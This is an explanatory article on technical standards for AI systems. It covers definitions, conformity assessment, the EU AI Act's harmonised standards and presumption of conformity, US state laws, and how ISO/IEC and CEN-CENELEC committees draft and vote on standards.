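# Technical standards for assessing AI systems

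## What is a technical standard, and what can it tell us about an AI system?

A technical standard is a voluntary document in which a recognised body sets out, by consensus, requirements, guidance or methods for repeated use. Standards set the size of A4 paper and shipping containers, and manufacturers have long used them to show customers and regulators that a product is safe. Standards bodies now write them for artificial intelligence too. Some AI standards define basic terms, while others cover how a company should manage the risks of the AI it builds or how a laboratory should measure a model's errors. Companies use them to organise their work, buyers write them into contracts, and the European Union's AI Act relies on them for most of its technical detail.

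People who favor standards over detailed legal rules argue that assessors who follow the same standard will reach similar results, and that a committee can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. Both claims depend on what the standard contains and who checks compliance.

### Three marks of a standard

The most widely used definition of a technical standard comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines a standard in its entry *standard* (2013) as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The EU regulation on European standardisation, in the text on EUR-Lex (2024), explicitly includes voluntariness, defining a standard as a technical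 specification "with which compliance is not compulsory".

A standard is voluntary if ignoring it does not in itself break the law. A hospital can still refuse to buy from suppliers that don't follow the standard, and a supplier that signs a contract naming it is then obliged to the hospital to meet its requirements.

In standards work, consensus means roughly that no important interest maintains its opposition on a point of substance, which is a weaker condition than unanimity. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) lists consensus among the founding principles of European standardisation, along with openness, transparency and independence from special interests, and calls for the involvement of public authorities and small firms. A committee can fall short of these aims. The European Commission's *General FAQ* names CEN, CENELEC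 and ETSI as the three recognised bodies for Europe.

People also use the word "standard" loosely, for almost anything that influences how companies build AI. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. A law may forbid the company to discriminate, and a court can punish it if it does. An ethical principle such as "AI should be fair" binds nobody and gives an engineer nothing to measure. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found repeated complaints in earlier reviews of the field that many proposals are too abstract to apply. The company may also have a fairness policy, but it wrote that policy alone and can change it at any time.

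A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that produces a score, and anyone can publish one. The score shows how the software did on those cases. It does not show what score is good enough, whether the cases resemble the people who will apply, or what the company should do if the score drops after an update. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, add that benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching, and that a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. A standard can use a benchmark, but it also has to specify the test conditions, the records to keep, and perhaps a threshold.

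Agarwal and Nene arrange all this in five layers, with fairness as their example. A law requires AI systems to be fair, a standard turns fairness into specific requirements, an assessment procedure sets out how to check them, tools and metrics measure the system, and certification confirms that it has met the criteria. In practice, the layers can overlap. Agarwal and Nene list an Indian government standard on AI fairness as both a standard and an assessment procedure because it does both jobs. They also count the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, as a standard. The framework is voluntary and companies use it much like a standard, but it does not meet the definition above because a government agency issued it without a vote by any standards body's members.

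### Shall, should, may and can

Standards committees draft in a controlled vocabulary, because the verb in a clause decides whether a user can fail it. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility, as Bisconti and Galisai explain. Four invented clauses about the hiring software show the difference:

- The provider shall record which version of the model it tested.
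- The provider should repeat the test on a second set of applications.
- The provider may use synthetic applications in the test.
- Repeated tests can give different results.

A company that kept no record of the version does not conform. Skipping the second set of applications does not rule out conformity, though an auditor might ask why. The clause on synthetic applications is there to prevent an objection, and the one on repeated tests only states a fact about testing.

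Drafters also label each part of the text as normative or informative. Normative text contains the provisions, while informative text gives explanation and background. An annex can be either, so its label is worth checking. For example, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which defines the terms used in assessing conformity, has an annex on general principles that is labelled "informative", so nobody has to conform to it.

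A requirement that uses "shall" can still be imprecise. ISO/IEC's vocabulary defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", and it can be detailed or general. "The provider shall report the error rate for men and for women" and "The provider shall take appropriate steps to reduce bias" are both requirements. Two assessors will probably agree on whether a company has reported its error rates, but they may well disagree about which steps are appropriate. Much of the argument about whether standards produce consistent assessments is about how many clauses are as loose as the second example.

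### What AI standards are about

What a company can show by following a standard depends on the standard's subject. AI standards address several quite different things:

- Terminology. ISO/IEC 22989 defines the basic concepts of AI, so that a buyer and a seller who use the same term in a contract mean the same thing by it.
- Management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, which Agarwal and Nene describe as the first management system standard for AI, concerns how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, handles risk and corrects itself.
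- Risk guidance. ISO/IEC 23894 offers advice on managing the risks particular to AI.
- Measurement and test methods. ISO/IEC 24029-2 provides a methodology for assessing the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they hold up when something disturbs their inputs.
- Requirements for the assessors themselves. ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

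These differences are easy to miss in a supplier's brochure. A company that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 has shown something about how it runs itself, but someone has to test its hiring software to find out whether the software ranks applicants accurately. Engineers can use the test method in ISO/IEC 24029-2 to assess robustness, but somebody still has to decide how much robustness is enough for the use in question. A company can follow the advice in ISO/IEC 23894 and say so, but a certificate against it would make little sense because guidance contains no requirements.

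### Who checks whom

This checking is called conformity assessment. ISO/IEC defines it as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and notes that the result can also be negative. The object assessed can be a product, a process, an organisation, a person or a claim. Testing and auditing are two activities often used to assess AI. Testing determines a characteristic of the object by following a set procedure, such as running the hiring software on a thousand past applications and counting its mistakes. In an audit, auditors gather information about the object, typically by examining records and interviewing staff, and evaluate how far it meets the requirements.

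The vocabulary sorts assessments by who performs them. If the maker of the hiring software checks it, or pays an outside consultant to check it under the maker's control, that is a first-party assessment. If an employer checks the software before buying it, that is a second-party assessment. ISO/IEC also include in this group assessments by anyone who represents users' interests, such as consumer organisations and even regulators who enforce consumer protection laws. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the product.

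The statement issued after a successful assessment is called a declaration if it comes from the product's maker and a certification if it comes from an independent body. The vocabulary has no special term for a customer's statement, presumably because a satisfied customer can buy the product without issuing one.

A certificate is only as reliable as the body that issues it, so certification bodies are themselves assessed. In accreditation, an authoritative body formally attests that a certification body or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of assessment. Only assessors are accredited, so a software company that advertises itself as "accredited" to ISO/IEC 42001 is using the wrong word. When an AI developer wants a certificate for its management system, a certification body audits the developer against ISO/IEC 42001. An accreditation body assesses the certification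 body, partly against ISO/IEC 42006. Other accreditation bodies then assess that accreditation body, a process termed "peer assessment" in the vocabulary.

So the chain ends with organisations that vouch for one another. This is less worrying when a government backs the accreditation body, as is often the case, but ISO/IEC note that an accreditation body's authority can also come from contracts or market acceptance.

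A certificate also has a defined scope and is valid only for a limited time. It may cover only one of the holder's ten product lines, and a reader who doesn't check the scope can easily assume it covers everything. To keep the certificate valid, the certifier repeats parts of the assessment at intervals, a process known in the vocabulary as surveillance. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder stops meeting the requirements. Even a valid certificate "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", according to ISO/IEC. Any legal force has to come from another source, such as a contract or a statute.

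### Horizontal and sectoral standards

A horizontal standard applies across all sectors. One example is EN 18286, a European quality management standard for companies that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as "not specific to any sector". A sectoral standard, or profile, adapts general requirements to one use, such as medical diagnosis or rail transport.

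The division exists because AI is usually a component of a larger system, and the danger depends on that system. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a model that predicts equipment failure. The risk comes from how operators interpret the predictions, how maintenance schedules change in response, and how repeated false alarms affect operators' trust. A horizontal standard can require the provider to manage risks, document its data and measure robustness. But it cannot set a performance threshold that suits every use, because a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease.

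Bisconti and Galisai propose putting the methods in the horizontal standard and the thresholds in the profiles. A general robustness standard would define families of tests, for instance on how a model behaves with data unlike its training data. A clinical profile would use the same tests and add minimum figures for sensitivity (the share of sick patients the tool catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). A rail profile could reuse the tests with different figures. Laboratories would then need only one set of methods and tools, but providers would have to collect evidence for both layers, and the authorities would have to understand both. Bisconti and Galisai see a risk that each authority will assume another one is responsible for a particular check.

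This proposal for how the layers should fit together works only if someone writes the profiles. Where a sector has none, a company can conform fully to a horizontal standard, and its customer will know only that the company followed a recognised process. The customer will have to judge alone whether the system is good enough for the job.

### The EU AI Act

Much of the current interest in AI standards comes from the EU's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in July 2026. The Act divides AI systems into four levels of risk, from practices it bans to uses it leaves almost alone. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as examples CV-sorting software for recruitment and safety components in critical infrastructure such as transport. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or put their own name on them, will have binding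 duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and more. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, these rules apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act contains little technical detail, so the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply it through standards in ten areas. The amending law, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), refers to those standards as providing "technical solutions" for providers. Using them remains voluntary, but a provider that follows a standard the EU has formally cited is legally presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. The Act also requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the European Commission's *Article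 43* page gives the procedure as internal control, in which the provider checks its own system without a notified body (an independent assessor designated by an EU state).

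## How does a standard differ from a prescriptive rule?

A prescriptive rule is a binding rule that dictates the means a company must use, not only the result it must reach. "Fit a fire door 44 millimetres thick" is a prescriptive rule if a building law contains it. "People must have time to escape a fire" is not, because the builder can choose how to achieve it. A technical standard differs from both because it is voluntary. However, a standard can still dictate means in great detail, and a law can put companies that ignore it at a disadvantage, so supporters' common claim that standards are flexible or "non-prescriptive" is only partly true.

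### Means, results and management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three forms of regulation. Technology-based regulation prescribes the means, performance-based regulation prescribes the result, and management-based regulation directs an organisation to plan how it will reach a public goal. To reduce solvent vapour from paint factories, for example, a government could order every factory to install a certain filter, limit the vapour that leaves each chimney, or order each factory to study where its vapour comes from and then write and follow a plan to reduce it.

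A regulator can prescribe a filter only if it knows of one that works in every factory, and can set an emissions limit only if it can measure what leaves the chimney. Management-based regulation requires neither kind of knowledge, so it is attractive where firms differ a great deal and harm is hard to measure, as is the case in much of AI. Coglianese and Lazer studied cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and argue that the approach can be effective.

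Management-based regulation also has drawbacks. In a 2001 working paper, Coglianese and Lazer describe it as shifting discretion over policy from the government to the firm. In their 2003 article, they add that regulators have to step in at several stages of production, and that it is often unclear what "good management" is.

### One duty in three forms

An event log is an automatic record of what a system did and when, roughly like an aircraft's flight recorder. A requirement to keep one could take any of the three forms. The rules below are invented examples for software that ranks job applicants.

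| Form | The rule | What the developer decides | What the inspector does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The system shall record the time of each ranking, the model version, the application number, the score and the recruiter who reviewed it. | How to store the records, and little else | Opens the log and looks for five fields |
| Performance-based | An investigator shall be able to reconstruct any ranking of the past two years from the system's records. | Which events to record, and in what form | Picks some old rankings and tries to reconstruct them |
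| Management-based | The provider shall identify events that could signal harm, document which ones it records and why, and review the list after each update. | Which events matter, and how much recording is enough | Reads the plan, judges the reasoning and checks that the provider followed it |

Two inspectors who apply the prescriptive version will almost always agree, since a field is either in the log or missing. But whoever wrote the rule had to guess which fields would matter. If the provider later adds a feature that searches applicants' social media, it can leave those searches out of the log and still comply.

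The performance-based version covers the searches, because nobody could reconstruct the ranking without them. But it is harder to inspect, because the inspector can only try a sample of rankings and has to decide how complete a reconstruction must be. With a large neural network, the records may contain every input and score without showing why the model preferred one applicant to another.

Under the management-based version, a provider that knows its software well can choose better events than any legislator could. But a careless provider can write a thin plan and follow it faithfully, and the inspector then has to argue about the plan's quality, which is much harder than pointing to a missing field.

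The EU AI Act uses more than one of these forms in a single article. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, every high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to spotting new risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring the system in operation. These requirements are close to the performance-based form. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act does not specify which data to record, and suggests, among other things, identifying the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour and giving each dataset a unique identifier.

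Article 12 is prescriptive about remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The log must contain the start and end time of each use, the reference database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The legislators presumably required this detail because a false match can lead to the arrest of the wrong person, and a court would ask for these facts.

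### The New Approach

The provider of the hiring software therefore knows from Article 12 what its logs must achieve, but not what to put in them. The EU leaves this gap on purpose. In its early decades, the European Community tried to write technical details into its laws product by product, and progress was slow because national governments had to agree unanimously. As the European Ombudsman explains, the "New Approach" of 1985 restricted legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. An essential requirement states a result without the technical means of reaching it. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

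Elected legislators are meant to decide how much protection people should get, and engineers are meant to work out how to provide it. This works reasonably well for pressure vessels. The two jobs are harder to separate when the subject is fairness, because somebody has to decide how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable, which is a political question even if the answer is a number.

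*Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of standards under the AI Act, calls the high-risk requirements "deliberately abstract" and describes standards as a way to make them "more prescriptive". In the EU system, the standard is therefore meant to be stricter than the law, which reverses the usual contrast between strict laws and flexible standards.

The Commission's instructions to the drafters are mixed and leave room for all three forms of rule. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based". In the annex, however, the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based" specifications, with objectively verifiable criteria where applicable. On accuracy, the standards should require providers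 to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics, which is mostly a process. Because a committee can't consider every use of AI, the standards should at least cover a range of technical solutions for the manufacturer to choose from.

### Article 40, step by step

Article 40 of the AI Act gives harmonised standards their legal effect. Suppose CEN and CENELEC have finished a standard on logging, and the provider of the hiring software wants to rely on it.

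The provider first has to find out whether the EU has cited the standard. To cite a standard, the Commission assesses whether it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, then publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Publication by CEN and CENELEC is not enough. EN 18286, the quality management standard, was the first AI Act standard to be cited. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. A company that followed it in August gained no legal benefit until October. Even now, most of the benefit is still to come, because the duties on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

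The provider then has to actually conform to the standard, and claiming on its website that it conforms has no effect. The provider can also follow only part of the standard, because Article 40 refers to "harmonised standards or parts thereof".

If the software conforms, the law presumes that it meets the Act's requirements until someone shows otherwise (the presumption of conformity). The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", in the wording reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page. To show that extent, the Commission's request calls for an Annex Z in every standard, which matches the standard's clauses to provisions of the Act and lists relevant requirements that the standard leaves out. A clause that only refers to another standard may not be presented as covering what that other standard covers. If the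 logging standard dealt with daily operation but not with substantial modifications, the provider would have to show in some other way that its logs capture modifications. Conforming to the logging standard would also give the provider no presumption that it meets the Act's requirements on bias.

The wording also leaves it unclear whether following EN 18286 gives a provider the presumption of conformity. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) grants the presumption for "the requirements set out in Section 2", which concern matters such as logging, accuracy and human oversight. The duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, which is in Section 3, so read literally, the presumption does not cover it. The legislators seem to assume that it does. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, requires the Commission to request further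 standards that ease "presumption of conformity" with the requirements or obligations of both sections. Authorities will probably accept that EN 18286 gives the presumption for Article 17, but providers would have more legal certainty if Article 40(1) mentioned Section 3.

A presumption of conformity matters most when a provider and an authority disagree. The European Commission's FAQ explains that the presumption shifts the regulatory burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. Without a cited standard, an inspector who doubts the logs can ask the provider to demonstrate that they are adequate, and an inconclusive argument counts against the provider. If the provider followed a cited standard, it counts against the inspector instead. The inspector can still win by showing that the provider did not follow the standard, in which case no presumption arises, or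 by proving that the logs fall short of Article 12 even though the provider followed every clause. The second route takes far more work, since the inspector has to find a failure that both the committee and the Commission missed.

Article 40 also allows for standards on general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for these models. Providers can rely on it, but the preamble to the 2026 amendment notes that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity.

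### How far the label "non-prescriptive" holds

In the strict legal sense, the label is correct. A provider can lawfully sell hiring software without following any harmonised standard, as long as the software meets the Act's requirements. Some providers will have good technical reasons not to follow the standards. The Commission asked for standards that reflect the "state of the art", which it defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. A company with a newer and better way to keep logs can therefore use it before a standard includes it.

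A provider that departs from the standards must explain its alternative in the technical documentation, which every provider of a high-risk system has to write. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, from the system's architecture to signed test reports. Point 7 requires a list of the cited standards that the provider applied. A provider that applied none must instead give "a detailed description of the solutions adopted", including any other relevant standards it used. A company could mention ISO/IEC 42001 here, although that standard carries no presumption of conformity under the Act. For logging, a provider that followed the standard may need only a line naming it, while one that made its own choice of events might write several pages to defend it. The amended Article 11, reproduced on EUR-Lex, lets small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, use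 a simplified form for the documentation. But these companies are also the least likely to have an engineer and a lawyer free to work out an alternative, so most of them will probably follow the standard anyway.

For biometric systems, whether a provider applies the standards affects who may assess the system. Under Article 43(1), as published on the European Commission's page, a provider that has applied harmonised standards may either assess its own system or use a notified body. A provider that has not applied them, or has applied only part of them, must use a notified body. The same is true if no harmonised standards exist and the Commission has not issued common specifications (its own technical rules). If the EU has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system,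 the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

A biometrics company has a commercial reason to follow the standards, because doing so can help it avoid an outside assessment, which takes time and money. Following EN 18286 alone would not be enough to avoid the notified body, because the company also needs standards for accuracy, robustness and the other requirements on the system itself. The provider of the hiring software does not have this reason, because it checks its own system whether or not it follows a standard. The Commission can change this later, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies are available.

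Some EU product laws let a manufacturer do without an independent assessment if it has applied harmonised standards for the product. Under Article 43(3), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2. A manufacturer that instead uses its own method for even one requirement, such as robustness, loses the option, however good the method is.

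The text of a standard can also be as prescriptive as any law. The standard for A4 paper fixes the sheet at 210 by 297 millimetres, within a small tolerance. In AI, *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, refers to the "mandatory 'shall' requirements" in the draft of EN 18286. A company can't claim conformity with the whole standard if it chooses to meet only some of them.

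Whether a document is binding is a separate question from how much choice it leaves to those who follow it, and much of the confusion comes from treating the two as one. The AI Act's list for biometric logs and its general duty to keep logs are both binding, but the list leaves very little choice and the general duty leaves a lot. The A4 standard and ISO/IEC 42001 are both voluntary, but A4 is rigid, while ISO/IEC 42001 leaves an organisation to decide a great deal for itself. Standards are non-prescriptive in the sense that companies may ignore them, although doing so is expensive for biometric systems and some products. Whether their contents are non-prescriptive depends on the clauses of each standard.

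### The NIST framework in US state law

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40 for AI. Some states have instead tried to give voluntary documents a role in deciding whether a company broke the law.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the best-known attempt, required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs or housing. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), organisations that used AI for these decisions could show reasonable care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. LawFuel, a legal news site, gives ISO/IEC 42001 as the alternative. The Act also offered a defence to a company that found and fixed its own violation and otherwise followed these documents or an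 equivalent. It was a form of management-based regulation that used voluntary documents to define good management.

Colorado's legislators named documents that already existed, so companies did not have to wait for a committee to write them, as they do in the EU. But NIST wrote its framework as voluntary guidance, not as a legal test, so a company and the state's attorney general could easily have disagreed over whether a programme was "consistent" with it.

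The Act never took effect. A working group that Governor Jared Polis created in October 2025 released a replacement in March 2026, and the legislature adopted it nearly verbatim (*Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon). Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme, the annual impact assessments and the affirmative defences. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, still recommends following NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, but notes that this is "no longer a codified legal defense in Colorado".

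The new law relies on notices and records, and Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* describes the main duties. Developers must keep records for three years. Organisations that use the technology must tell people before it materially influences a consequential decision about them. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, they must also describe the decision in plain language and explain the technology's role. These duties are much closer to prescriptive rules, and an inspector can check some of them just by comparing dates. Colorado has moved from requiring companies to manage risk to requiring them to disclose decisions. A company that manages its risks badly can now comply with the AI law by sending the right notices on time, although existing discrimination laws still apply.

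SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. When Polis signed it, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. According to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, the federal government had joined xAI's suit against the original Act, and an executive order of December 2025 sought to limit state AI laws and named the Colorado statute. An executive order can't override a state law by itself because, as GLACIS points out, only Congress or a court can do that, and neither had done so by June 2026.

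The NIST framework still has a legal role in Texas. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, protects a company that finds its own violation through internal review, provided the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but does not specify which standards to adopt.

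### Procurement, contracts and negligence

Governments also use standards when they buy things. In the US, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. In most of the UK, the Procurement Act 2023 encourages public buyers to describe the performance they need rather than a design. A buyer that names a UK standard must also accept a foreign one if the supplier can satisfy the buyer that the two are equivalent.

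A private contract can make a standard more binding than the AI Act does, because a supplier that has agreed to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't use its own method instead, even if it thinks that method is better. Bright Defense reports that ISO/IEC 42001 has become a vendor requirement in corporate buying reviews. This is a vendor's blog post, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is, but the claim is plausible because a purchasing department can ask for a certificate much more easily than it can examine a model.

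Standards also matter in negligence cases, where the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. American and English courts treat a published standard as useful but not conclusive evidence of what careful people in the trade do. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable because the boats lacked working radios that would have warned of a storm. Tugboat owners had not generally adopted radios yet, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what care requires. In *Ward v Ritz Hotel*, decided in England in 1992, a man had fallen over a balcony railing that was lower than a British Standard recommended. The Court of Appeal treated the standard as strong evidence of what safety required, although it was not legally binding.

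An AI developer could likewise cite its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that it ran its business carefully, but the certificate would not settle whether the developer should have tested for the fault that caused the harm. If competent developers have learned of a new way for such software to fail since the standard was published, a company that ignores that kind of failure may be negligent even if it meets every requirement in the standard.

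### The United Kingdom outside the AI Act

The UK has no general AI statute with essential requirements that a standard could support. British ministers can designate standards under product safety laws kept after Brexit, and following a designated standard creates a presumption much like the EU's, but only where there is a law for the standard to support. BSI, the national standards body, has nevertheless issued the European quality management standard in Britain. Its *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) page presents the standard as support for meeting "applicable regulatory requirements". For a British company that sells hiring software only in the UK, the standard is a voluntary guide, and perhaps useful evidence of care if someone sues. If the company also sells the software in the EU, the AI Act applies to it, and it can rely on the citation of October 2026 as an EU company can.

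## Who writes AI standards, and how does a draft become one?

BSI issued EN 18286 in Britain because it belongs to CEN, whose members must all publish European standards as national ones. The members of most of the main standards organisations are national bodies, such as BSI, Germany's DIN and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). These bodies send experts to write the text and then vote on it. A company has no vote of its own, so to change a draft it usually has to persuade a national committee first.

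### The international committee

ISO deals with most subjects and IEC with electrical and electronic technology. Computing concerns both, so they share a computing committee, JTC 1. In 2017, JTC 1 set up a subcommittee for AI, SC 42, and ANSI runs its secretariat. According to ISO, SC 42 writes general AI standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees that develop applications of AI. It has formal links with other committees, including those on railways, medical devices and dentistry.

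Sources differ on how many standards SC 42 has produced. *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue from the reseller iTeh Standards, listed 45 published standards in April 2026. ISO's own page lists 58 standards from the committee as contributing to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. ISO may be counting drafts as well, or the total may have grown since April.

The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), a joint rulebook, sets out how such committees work. A national body can join a committee as a participating member (P-member), which has to vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observing member (O-member), which can attend meetings and comment. In a joint committee, each country has one vote, even if different organisations represent it in ISO and IEC. A P-member that misses a formal vote gets a reminder, and if it doesn't respond satisfactorily within four weeks, it becomes an O-member.

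Some outside organisations can take part without a vote. In SC 42, these include the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. They may nominate experts, and the committee should treat their comments like those of a national body. Only non-profit organisations are eligible, so a single company can't get this status.

### How an expert gets in

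Suppose an engineer at the company that makes the hiring software thinks a draft defines accuracy badly. She applies to her national standards body, which typically has a committee that follows SC 42's work. If the body is a P-member, it can appoint her to the working group writing the draft. She needs an appointment from a national body or a liaison organisation to take part, although the convenor, who leads the group, may invite a guest to up to two meetings.

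Experts appointed by a national body act "in a personal capacity", as ISO/IEC put it, and don't officially represent their country. An expert can argue for whatever definition she thinks is right, and her country can later vote against the text she helped write. Her independence is limited, though, because her employer probably pays for her time and the rule on personal capacity doesn't stop her from considering its commercial interests.

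Experts join the European committee for AI in the same way, by applying through a national body.

### From proposal to publication

The current rules came into force on 5 October 2026. ISO (2026) explained in a circular that they replace separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1, so SC 42 now follows the same procedure as other committees. A full International Standard normally goes through these stages:

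| Stage | Document | What it needs to move on | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and at least five P-members that will supply experts (four in a small committee) | 12-week vote, sometimes cut to 8 |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in the working group | No separate limit |
| Committee | Committee draft | Consensus among P-members, as judged by the chair | 8 to 16 weeks for comments on each draft |
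| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12-week vote |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard | The same as at enquiry | 6-week vote |
| Publication | International Standard | Correction of errors | 6 weeks |

Countries' promises of experts at the proposal stage matter because voting for a project is much easier than working on it. Even a proposal with overwhelming support fails if too few countries offer experts to write the text.

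Most of the debate about a standard's content is supposed to happen at the committee draft stage. National bodies send comments, the committee has to respond to each one, and the chair can circulate further drafts until the members agree. The chair may skip this stage if the working group's experts already agree on the text.

At the enquiry stage, every national body in ISO and IEC can vote, including those that never joined SC 42. A body that would approve the draft only if the committee changed a clause has to vote no and give technical reasons. Abstentions and no votes without technical comments don't count.

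When only P-members vote, a draft needs three-quarters of the votes, not just two-thirds, because it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 in favour and 9 against. That is more than two-thirds in favour, but 30 per cent of the votes are negative, so the draft fails. If ten other countries, which took no part in writing the draft, also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 22.5 per cent and it passes.

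If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee usually prepares a final draft, and members can vote yes, vote no or abstain. Nobody can make technical changes to it during the vote, and the committee keeps any comments for the next review of the standard.

ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing test results during drafting doesn't count towards the limit, which should help committees that want to try out a test method before they standardise it.

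### What counts as consensus

An objection counts against consensus only if it comes from an important interest. The chair, in consultation with the committee's manager, decides which interests are important. For example, consumer groups might object throughout the drafting to a clause that lets a provider choose its own measure of fairness. If the chair decides that these groups are not an important interest, the committee records their objection and continues.

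Objections can't block a draft, even if the chair decides that they count as sustained opposition, which ISO/IEC state is "not akin to a right to veto". The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objections, but they don't have to succeed. The objectors can appeal. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus on a revised draft, approval by two-thirds of the participating members (P-members) who vote can settle the question.

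Without rules like these, one stubborn participant could block any standard. But the rules leave a lot to the judgment of the chair, who is also responsible for getting the project finished. "Adopted by consensus" means that the committee heard the objections and a large majority of countries accepted the result, though some of the people affected may still think the standard is wrong.

### Quicker and weaker documents

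Committees can also publish documents that need fewer votes or less agreement than an International Standard. These documents can all skip the enquiry stage and go to an eight-week ballot.

A technical specification (TS) is meant for subjects that are still developing, or for a draft that failed to win approval as a full standard. It needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members that vote. It can contain requirements, so a company can conform to it. ISO/IEC TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias in machine learning, is an example.

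A committee can publish a publicly available specification (PAS) to meet an urgent market need if a simple majority of the P-members voting approve it. The committee can write the text itself or take over a document from an outside organisation. Two competing specifications can exist on the same subject. A PAS lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

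A technical report (TR) also needs only a simple majority, but it can contain only information, not requirements, recommendations or permissions. SC 42's report on bias in AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 24027, may be useful to the makers of the hiring software, but they can't conform to it. A buyer who sees an ISO/IEC number in a brochure should therefore check whether the letters TS, PAS or TR come before the number.

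### CEN, CENELEC and the others

CEN and CENELEC divide the work in Europe roughly as ISO and IEC do internationally. They created their joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. Its job is to adopt suitable international standards and write European ones where European law, markets or society need something different. By September 2025, people from organisations in more than 20 countries were taking part, according to the secretariat's presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

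JTC 21 has five working groups. Working Group 1 coordinates the others and hosts a forum meant to keep the standards consistent with one another. Working Group 2 handles the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents small firms, leads this group. The other three work on engineering, foundational and societal questions, and cybersecurity.

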